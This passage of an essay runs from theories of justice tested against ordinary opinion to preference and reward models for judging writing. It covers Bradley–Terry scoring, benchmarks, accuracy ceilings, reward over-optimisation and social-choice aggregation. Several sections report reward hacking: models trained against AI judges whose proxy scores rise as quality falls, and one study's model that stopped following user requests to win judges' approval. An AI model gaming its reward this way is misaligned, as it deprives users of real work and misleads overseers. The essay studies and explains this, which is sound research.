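The political theorist David Miller argued in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) that philosophers should test their theories partly against what ordinary people believe. Philosophers already rely on their own intuitions about cases, and they are a small and unusual group. A theory of justice is also meant to guide people who have to live together, so they should be able to come to accept it. Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert argued more cautiously in *Empirical Social Choice* (2012) that questionnaires can't prove a principle right, but can expose distinctions that a theory has missed and help predict whether people would support a policy. The grapefruit study exposed such a distinction when it found that the same formula needed two different answers.

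Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that a survey of opinions would be worth little, because self-interest biases people's answers, but that agreement reached under impartial conditions has some ethical standing. They accepted that the agreement would lose this standing if the participants' backgrounds explained their choices.

In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), G. A. Cohen denied that basic principles rest on facts. Suppose someone says that people should keep their promises because others can't carry out their plans unless they do. That fact supports the principle only if people ought to help one another carry out their plans. If someone defends this second principle with another fact, that fact also needs a principle to make it relevant. Cohen argued that the chain must end in a principle that no fact supports. By this argument, the fact that most groups in the experiments chose a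 floor supports having one only if some principle makes their agreement relevant, such as the principle that a rule is just if impartial people would accept it. Repeating the experiments with more groups could not establish such a principle.

Cohen's argument is about what makes a principle true, while Miller's is mainly about how anyone could find out. People's judgements, like a jury's verdict, might be evidence of something that would be true whatever they thought. But Cohen's argument rules out treating agreement as the ultimate source of justice. For example, a majority may have the authority to set a tax rate without its vote making that rate just.

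Evidence can also be misleading, and the main worry is that people adapt to injustice. Amartya Sen and Jon Elster described how people who have little hope of something may stop wanting it. They may also come to believe they are owed less. A woman who grew up in a family where the men ate first may sincerely call that arrangement fair, and a survey of such families would show a consensus. A veil of ignorance helps only a little, because it hides people's future income from them but doesn't remove the influence of their upbringing. Income floors were popular in communist Poland and Ronald Reagan's United States, which makes it less likely that the preference for them is a purely local habit, though the participants were students in every country.

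The worry affects some findings more than others. Students who expect to earn well have an obvious reason to dislike a cap on incomes, and one told the group of plans to make "a hell of a lot of money". It is harder to see how self-interest or unjust custom would lead people to compensate Smith for his metabolism but not for his tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected that theorists would one day have to reject some popular judgements and keep the theory. They would then need to explain why those judgements were mistaken, and counting how many people shared them would not be enough.

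## How well models learn patterns of human preference

Freedman and colleagues' kidney scores and Koster and colleagues' virtual voters both relied on *preference models*, statistical models that predict which option people will choose. AI developers fit much larger preference models to judgements of text. They call a preference model a *reward model* when they use its score to train another model.

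### From comparisons to scores

A preference model usually starts with pairwise comparisons. It gives each option a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(score B − score A))

Suppose story A scores 1.5 and story B scores 0.7. The exponential of −0.8 is about 0.45, so the model predicts that A will win 1/1.45, or 69%, of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The formula also gives predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. If a third story, C, scores −0.1, B should beat C 69% of the time and A should beat C 83% of the time.

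To fit the scores, developers penalise the model for each recorded choice by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.69, the penalty is 0.37 when the reader picks A and 1.17 when the reader picks B. Training minimises the total penalty. A magazine's next submission has not been compared with other texts, so developers train a language model to read a text and output its score.

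The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an assumption about how people choose, set out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). Each person has a fixed utility for each option, adds a random error to it when judging, and picks the option with the higher total. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. But developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one set of scores, so a prediction of 69% for A could reflect either noise, with every reader picking A about 69% of the time, or a difference in values, with 69% of readers firmly preferring A and the rest firmly preferring B.

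### Models that write reasons or rubrics

*Generative* reward models write an analysis of both options before naming the better one, rather than giving only a score. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better continuation in each pair but hadn't recorded why. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, swapping the order of the continuations. They kept about 1,400 pairs where Gemini picked the screenwriter's choice both times, and trained another model to imitate those analyses. They then trained that model on further pairs, giving it 1 point when its verdict matched the recorded one and deducting 1 point when it didn't. The final model agreed with human judgements 68% of the time.

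The reasons such a model writes are not the screenwriters' reasons. Gemini supplied the first ones, and the later training rewarded only the verdict.

Developers can also derive rubrics from preferences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one model to write criteria for a request and another to apply them to two responses. Both models were rewarded when the verdict matched the recorded preference, and each was trained while the other stayed fixed. In one test case, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent. One earlier judging model chose an answer about armed conflict, and another produced confused output with no verdict. The learned rubric began with a rule that the response must directly address whether a thumb war is violent, and this rule decided the comparison. The rule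 is close to a partial check, but the same rubric also asked for a "balanced analysis", which still takes judgement to recognise.

### Replacing a judge with a formula

In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to predict that psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas' correlation with the diagnoses averaged 0.31, slightly higher than the psychologists' own average of 0.28.

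The usual explanation is that the formula removes noise. A tired psychologist may judge two similar patients differently, but a formula doesn't. If the part of a judge's verdicts that the formula leaves out is unrelated to the truth, the judge's correlation with the truth equals the formula's correlation with the truth multiplied by the correlation between judge and formula. If those are 0.5 and 0.8, the judge's correlation with the truth is 0.4, so the formula is more accurate. But if the judge notices something real that the formula can't express, leaving it out makes the formula less accurate.

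Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the judges' own weights contributed little to the accuracy of formulas. On Goldberg's data, formulas with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.30, and formulas with equal weights reached 0.34. A formula could therefore beat a psychologist without learning how that psychologist weighed the evidence. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, pooled 249 tasks from 86 articles and found that replacing judges with models of their own judgements improved accuracy on average.

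All of these comparisons needed an outside criterion, such as the diagnosis in Goldberg's study. No such criterion exists for whether a story is good, a lending rule is fair, or a year of life is worth a given amount of pain. In these domains, researchers can only test preference models against more human judgements. A model that departs from those judgements counts as wrong, even when it has corrected for the judges' noise.

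### Tests on stories and other writing

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) assembled 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from stories that Reddit users had voted on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models without special training, agreed with the human preference 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model and a generative model trained on the pairs both reached 78%. In a separate online study, the trained models' rankings of new AI-written stories were also closer to people's rankings.

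*Beyond Correctness* (2026) objects that Reddit votes also reflect popularity and timing. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers first removed texts with serious errors, so that a model couldn't succeed just by spotting mistakes. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

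Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing, and fourteen general language models averaged 53.9%. One of the three reward models that write out their reasoning, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The researchers conclude that models may need to reason explicitly to predict such preferences. But the other two reasoning reward models scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage. In the results table, two of the score-only models have identical English figures in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error.

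Accuracy varied widely by genre. One score-only model was right on 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs and 61.5% of Chinese role-playing pairs. Some of this variation comes from small samples. Nearly all the Chinese poetry figures are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, of which this model got two right. Small samples are a harder explanation to apply to English scripts, on which 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50%. This suggests that the models shared a standard for scripts that differed from the annotators'.

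WritingPreferenceBench includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This kind of filtering raises a model's measured accuracy. Suppose 80% of readers prefer the same story in half of all pairs, and readers split evenly on the other half. A model that always picks the popular story in the clear pairs and guesses in the others matches a randomly chosen reader 80% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, or 65% overall. Dropping the close pairs raises its accuracy to 80%, although the model hasn't changed. The dropped pairs are also the ones where conflicting values are most likely to matter. Because WritingPreferenceBench excludes many of the hardest cases, scores near 50% on it are worse results than the same scores would be on unfiltered pairs.

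Later tests have not reproduced the best result. When Xu and colleagues ran RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the English pairs, it scored 59.8%, compared with 81.8% earlier. The reason for the difference is unclear. The highest score in Xu and colleagues' tests was 63.2%, from their own rubric-based model.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, on part of the same benchmark. The models averaged about 58%, and giving them a rubric raised the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

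Chen and colleagues also showed the models each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 46.0% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0%, by picking whichever text was in the same position both times. Each such pair counts as half right, because one of the two verdicts is correct. DeepSeek's overall accuracy of 58.4% therefore implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdicts agreed. A consistent model can still be inaccurate. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 10.6% of pairs but was right on only about 57% of the rest.

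Accuracy also depends on who wrote the texts. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that a widely used judging method picked the preferred story in 94% of pairs when AI wrote both, but only 54% when a person wrote one of them. A high score on AI-written pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model could sort a magazine's submissions.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Perfect accuracy is impossible when readers disagree. Suppose 70% of readers prefer one story in every pair and 30% prefer the other. A model that always picks the popular story matches a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who the reader is. Two randomly chosen readers agree only 58% of the time, because both pick the popular story in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both pick the other in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

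The model beats human agreement by 12 points because it never picks the minority choice, whereas the average reader does so in 30% of cases, not because it detects anything in the stories that readers missed. The same limit applies in medicine, where doctors disagreed about HealthBench answers and people reversed their own choices between kidney patients.

The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on how researchers record the human verdict. If 70% of readers prefer one story in each pair, a model that always picks that story will match a single reader's choice 70% of the time. If the correct answer is instead the majority vote of three readers, the same model scores 78%, and with a very large panel it would score nearly 100%.

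*TASTE* (2026), a collection of graphic designs compared by panels of five designers, gives a ceiling of 74.1% for one of its measures. It describes this ceiling as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, and says that a model scoring above it "commits more confidently" where the average designer would waver. But the formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, so it records 60% agreement in a 3–2 split. Without their own votes, the three designers in the majority would each face a 2–2 tie among the others, and the two in the minority would each face a 3–1 majority against them. A designer would therefore score less than 74.1% against the other four.

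A safer method is to use different people for the ceiling and the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. If a model beats the ceiling, the researchers rule out superhuman performance and take the result as a sign that the ceiling was too low, that test answers leaked into training, or that the ceiling and test procedures didn't match.

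Pooled preferences may also be a poor guide to what any one person prefers. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on AI responses. When the researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's votes, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the pooled ranking. The correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo, the rating system from chess, so the low figure may partly reflect the difficulty of fitting a model to one person's votes.

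### What written criteria miss

Preference models succeed to some extent because people's choices follow patterns. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, asked how much of the pattern anyone could write down. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People made these judgements in ordinary life, not for a study. Conference reviewers accepted or rejected papers, prize juries picked winners, and Reddit users voted on stories and jokes.

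For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers compared three models:

- The *verifiable* model uses only programs, such as one that counts how many failing tests a change to some code fixes.
- The *articulable* model adds criteria in words, which a language model scores. One criterion for stories is whether the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud.
- The *full* model also reads the text itself and learns directly from people's recorded choices.

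A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so a model's predictive power is the amount by which its AUC exceeds 0.5. On votes for Reddit stories, the articulable model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria captured 0.165 out of 0.292, or 57% of what the full model could predict. The rest is the *articulability gap*. The *verifiability gap* is what the articulable model can predict but the programs can't.

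This gap could exist because the full model learned clues that have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. The researchers searched for such clues and corrected for them, which lowered the full model's AUC on the Reddit stories by about 0.05. They still estimate that the criteria missed between 34% and 43% of the shared preference. LitBench's models also learned from Reddit votes, so they may have picked up similar clues.

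The researchers might also have missed some good criteria. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the articulable model's AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, but the gains were levelling off, and the researchers estimated that it would never pass 0.668. They checked for missed criteria using capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If further searching mostly finds the same criteria again, few are probably left. Better wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 on any task, and using a better language model to apply them added at most 0.031. More flexible ways of combining the criteria made no difference.

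The part of the full model's score that the criteria couldn't reproduce accounted for 85% of the articulability gap, so it contained information about people's choices. In Goldberg's study, by contrast, most of what the formulas left out was apparently noise.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict about people's preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual mathematics tasks had gaps of up to 26%. Programs that check correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking a mathematics question would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while criteria such as a brief and clear argument reached about 0.65. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected, with written criteria capturing about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes on them.

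The gap also depended on who was judging. Experts' selections were the easiest to explain, and crowds' votes were the hardest. Best-of lists in fiction showed no gap. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. Spangher and colleagues see this as evidence of *collective tacit knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for norms that a group shares but that change too often to write down. Another possible explanation is that larger crowds contain more kinds of reader, and no short list of criteria would suit them all. The researchers tested a version of this explanation by fitting separate criteria to different subfields, but this didn't close the gap. They had data on individual raters only for peer review, so they can't fully separate the effect of unstated shared norms from that of differences between people.

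The articulable and full models can rank very different stories first. In one test with 22 stories about a necromancer, the articulable model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue, while the full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth. When the two models picked different winners from real groups of Reddit stories, the full model's choice was the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the articulable model's. For predicting which papers would be cited most, the ratio was 4.4.

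Two people also read texts that the full model rated highly but that didn't score highly on the criteria. Many of these texts were clearly written, had a twist or a surprising ending, or did something new. People could name these qualities easily but often struggled to describe them further, as Sibley would have expected.

The study shows that a model can learn part of a standard that the best available criteria leave out, as passport gates did with faces, though here the researchers had no independent fact to check the model's judgements against. It may still be possible to state that missing part. Programs and language models found or refined all the criteria, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor might do better. Some of the recorded choices are also poor measures of quality, since citations partly reflect how much attention a paper gets.

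### When reasons and scores diverge

People can check whether a model's written reasons are good, which seems to offer a way round this problem, but only if those reasons reflect what drives the score. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek rated 30 texts, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, and its written reasoning often listed "precise vocabulary" as a strength of the best ones. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages to weaken one feature at a time, for example by changing the house in *Beloved* from "spiteful" to "mean". DeepSeek scored every version out of 10 in five runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them once.

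| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Flatter rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Vocabulary affected both models' scores least, despite the praise for it in DeepSeek's responses. The averages also don't show the large differences between authors. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4, so no single weight for voice would describe DeepSeek's scores.

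The smaller loss from swapping a few words for synonyms doesn't prove that vocabulary matters less, because the swap alters a passage less than rewriting it in a neutral voice does. DeepSeek also recognised four of the five literary openings in the first part of the study, and may have kept giving credit to Morrison after her words had changed. Moëll had no human readers for comparison, and people might also praise an author's vocabulary while responding mainly to the shape of the sentences.

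## What happens when a learned preference model becomes the target

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench test preference models on texts that nobody wrote to score well with those models. When developers use a preference model as a reward, the new texts come from a system trained to raise its score. A preference model that picks the readers' favourite in 78% of existing pairs can still be unreliable on these new texts.

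Suppose a reward model has learned from readers' preferences to give higher scores to stories with vivid imagery. Its scores are reasonable for most stories and too high only for a few overwritten ones. If developers then train a writing model to raise this score, the writing model will add imagery for as long as the score keeps rising, until most of its stories are overwritten. The reward model's errors are then common instead of rare, even though it still scores stories the same way.

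### Scores that rise while quality falls

To measure this effect, researchers need human judgements of a very large number of new texts, which are expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

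The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

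Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets the early gain, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh it. For best-of-n, d depends only on n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, keeping the best of 6 responses would give a gold score of about 0.74, and the best of 148 would give the maximum of 1. The best of 22,000 would give only 0.75, even though its proxy score would be the highest of the three.

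Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error alone would not normally make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Texts that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point above it in true quality. Selecting for a higher score therefore yields half the apparent improvement, but more selection does not lower average quality. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had an unusual distribution or something else was wrong. The proxy may have learned a pattern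 that holds for ordinary texts but not for extreme ones, as in the imagery example.

Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit recorded choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

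More human data helps, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If M is the limit, doubling the improvement means making log M four times as large. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula leaves out constants, but it fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons.

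### Pseudo-literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for texts that an AI judge overrates. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he started with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and notices a surveillance camera. He then made the passage steadily stranger by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality. The most extreme versions were nearly meaningless, yet the models gave a high rating to one that begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

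Heilig published his first experiment in August 2025. By March 2026 he had tested versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, and found the same weakness even when the models reasoned before answering. After the first experiment, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, the change covered the known examples without removing the model's preference for phrases like them.

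Heilig wrote these sentences himself, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them. It does show that text few readers would admire can score highly, and a model could learn to produce such text during training. Heilig also worries that, because companies use AI models to judge the work of other models, one version could pass its preferences on to the next.

Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, replied that people may not be so different, since almost any form of reasoning has blind spots. Pennycook and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), where people on average found sentences that a program had assembled at random from impressive words at least somewhat profound. But a reader who admires one such sentence may be tired of them by the tenth, and another reader may never have liked them.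 A reward model applies the same standard millions of times, so a single blind spot can shape everything the writing model produces. Shevlin thought the weakness could leave processes with little human oversight, such as AI review of submissions to academic journals, "ripe for exploitation".

### Judges that reason first

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring a response might be harder to mislead. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that served as the gold standard. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to write out their reasoning first, partly by imitating gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then used each judge to train three language models.

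Immediate and reasoning judges seemed almost equally good on existing responses. The largest immediate judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b at an alpha of 0.88, and the best reasoning judge at 0.89. They had very different effects when used as training targets. Most models trained with an immediate judge eventually earned its top score of 9, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same responses rose and then collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse. Giving the judge a rubric raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b to 0.90 but didn't prevent the collapse either.

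With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. This would count as a success under Gao and colleagues' method, which defines quality as the gold model's score. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from their highest-scoring model, they found that it had consistently stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that still earned high scores from AI judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the responses, this small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop it.

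The other two language models did worse on the benchmark, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. But agreement with a judge on existing texts was almost no help in predicting what would happen in training. A second AI judge didn't catch the failure, but people did by reading the responses.

### Training on rubrics that improved the writing

Training against AI judges can also produce work that people prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a judge model scores each response against a checklist. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 then preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 57.5% of comparisons on the FictionBench benchmark. The model's score on HealthBench, the medical test, rose by 8.3%, or by 13.5% when each medical question had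 its own rubric.

These improvements are real, but those in fiction stopped early. The score on the fixed rubric kept rising, while the share of comparisons the model won levelled off within a few hundred training steps.

Motwani and colleagues wanted training to stay useful for longer without new human labels or a stronger judge. They relied on the fact that recognising a good story is often easier than writing one. To check that this held for Qwen3-4B, they had it write several stories for the same prompt, compare them and pick the best. GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to stories Qwen3-4B had written in a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories Qwen3-4B could choose from.

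The training method works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model to act as the judge.
2. Have the model in training write eight stories for one prompt.
3. Have the judge compare every pair on a single criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. Each story's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.
4. Adjust the model to make stories with above-average rewards more likely, and repeat with other prompts.
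5. After 100 training steps, add another criterion. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the other half. With four criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/6.

Comparisons help because ratings stop being informative once every story gets nearly full marks, whereas comparing stories still produces a winner. The researchers add criteria gradually because of a test in which they trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They therefore add a new criterion at about the point where training on the old one starts to lower overall quality.

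Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons (a kappa of about 0.53). GPT-5.2 gave a similar result on FictionBench, preferring the trained model's stories in 73.9% of comparisons. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred them by a smaller majority, 59.2%, yet gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original's.

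On HealthBench, the method raised the score by 14.6%. On a subset of questions whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, it raised the score by 25.4%, compared with 7.5% for the fixed rubric. Replacing comparisons with ordinary scores made little difference there. Motwani and colleagues explain that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than literary ones.

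The human readers compared the trained model only with the small model it started from, not with the fixed-rubric version or published fiction. The 70.5% therefore shows that the model improved, but not that its writing reached a high standard. Training also depended indirectly on human judgement, because someone wrote the rubric by hand.

### Merits that nobody listed

A rubric written before training can reward only the merits its writers thought of. In Gallie's example, a bowling team playing in bad conditions won praise for an achievement nobody had foreseen. Spangher and colleagues estimated that written criteria missed over a third of what Reddit readers' preferences for stories had in common.

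The test with a single criterion suggests that training can harm the merits a rubric doesn't list, since overall quality fell while the rewarded quality kept improving. Adding criteria protects the qualities they name, but others may still suffer. Broad criteria reduce the risk, because a judge that compares two stories for character development can respond to a kind of character that the rubric's writers never imagined. How often this happens is unknown.

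Authors can also revise a rubric when they notice a fault. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, has a criterion for overwrought prose, scored from 0 to 20. It covers sentences that sound plausible but mean nothing when examined, which describes Heilig's nonsense well, and long runs of metaphor, even if each metaphor is good. But it exempts elevated prose that "earns its texture", so the judge still needs taste to apply the criterion.

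Revising the criteria works better for removing faults than for preserving merits. Readers can complain about a bad sentence they see, but if training has made some unusual kind of story very unlikely, they will probably never see one and so won't ask for a criterion to protect it.

### Does optimised writing become more uniform?

Training a model to maximise a learned preference score can be expected to make its responses less varied. For any prompt, one response usually has the highest score, and a model that fully maximised the score would write that response every time. If 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, a model that maximises the majority's approval will write only spare prose. In practice, developers stop training long before this point or limit how far the model can move from where it started, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

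In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs considerably less varied than training on examples alone did. Motwani and colleagues measured *entropy*, which is higher when the model's next word is harder to predict. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value under the fixed rubric, and some stories repeated phrases or contained stray non-English text. It stayed at 93% under the gradual rubric. This is encouraging, but entropy concerns wording, so a model with high entropy could still tell the same story in many different words.

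It is less clear whether optimisation explains the recognisable style of today's leading models. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that they overuse several constructions that slow readers down, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and inanimate subjects. This overuse was weaker in essays than in conversations and differed noticeably between models. A shared style could also come from similar training texts. To attribute the style to the reward, researchers would have to compare each model's writing before and after it was trained on a reward.

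### What people need to judge during training

Collecting more comparisons of old texts is a poor defence against over-optimisation. The slow returns that Aouad and colleagues found apply when developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about which responses are better. If people compare what the model is writing now instead of old texts, their verdicts cover the unusual texts that training has started to produce. Koster and colleagues similarly had new groups play under each trained referee and used those games to improve the virtual players.

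People also have to decide when to stop training, because the proxy score doesn't show when quality has peaked. They could compare stories from the latest version with stories from an earlier one. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a sharp drop in quality would be obvious but a slow one could go unnoticed for some time.

Reading a sample of responses takes less effort and catches different problems. If a fault affects 5% of responses, a reader who checks 100 at random has a 99% chance of seeing it. If it affects one response in a thousand, the chance is only about 10%. The trick that Liu and colleagues discovered would have been obvious to anyone who read the first few responses.

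These readers should judge each text as a whole before reading the rubric, or they may overlook whatever it leaves out. They should also see stories by people and by earlier versions of the model, because they can't tell what training has removed by reading only the current version's stories.

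## Whether a learned pattern removes the value conflict behind it

Suppose a model could predict, almost without error, which of two stories a magazine's readers would prefer overall. The editors might stop arguing about whether invention matters more than feeling, since they could use the model to find out what readers want. Someone could likewise argue that a model that predicts the overall preference settles the conflict over a lending rule, a waiting list or a tax system.

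Whether a learned pattern settles the value conflict behind it depends on what "settled" means. When two patients need the same kidney and the hospital gives it to one of them, the conflict is settled in the sense that there is now a decision. It is settled in a second sense if the other patient accepts the decision. But that patient still needed the kidney, so they had a valid claim even though the hospital decided against it. In the most demanding sense, a conflict is settled only if the losing claim was never valid, for example if new tests show that the patient never needed a transplant.

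### How a reward model counts votes

When people disagree, a group's "overall preference" depends partly on how someone combines their views. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how standard reward models do this. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but that the model never sees, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge was following. The paper proves that fitting a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to choices affected by hidden context ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the other options.

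Take three stories. X is inventive, Y is moving, and Z is an earlier, weaker draft of Y. Of 100 readers, 60 rank them X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X.

| Story | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Y gets the highest score, although 60% of readers prefer X to Y. If the editors remove Z, which nobody prefers to Y, X wins by 60 to 40.

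*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the theorem. When training has minimised the penalty, the model's predicted average win rate for each option must equal the average in the data. Otherwise, a small change to that option's score would reduce the penalty further. An option's predicted average rises with its score, so the options with the highest averages in the data get the highest scores.

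For the three stories, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z. The model predicts that Y will beat X in 58% of comparisons, but the true figure is 40%. One set of scores can't reproduce all three win rates, so the fit is a compromise, and here it reverses the order of the two best stories. The model's ranking matches 67% of the readers' individual choices, while the ranking X, Y, Z would match 73%.

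The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that any option can be given any score, and that pairs are drawn evenly. Real training departs from all of these assumptions, and uneven sampling can change the winner. For example, X would come first if Z made up less than a fifth of the texts drawn for comparison. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the learned reward depends on which comparisons are in the data.

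Near-copies such as Z are common in AI training, because a language model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone still has to define how close two answers must be to count as neighbours.

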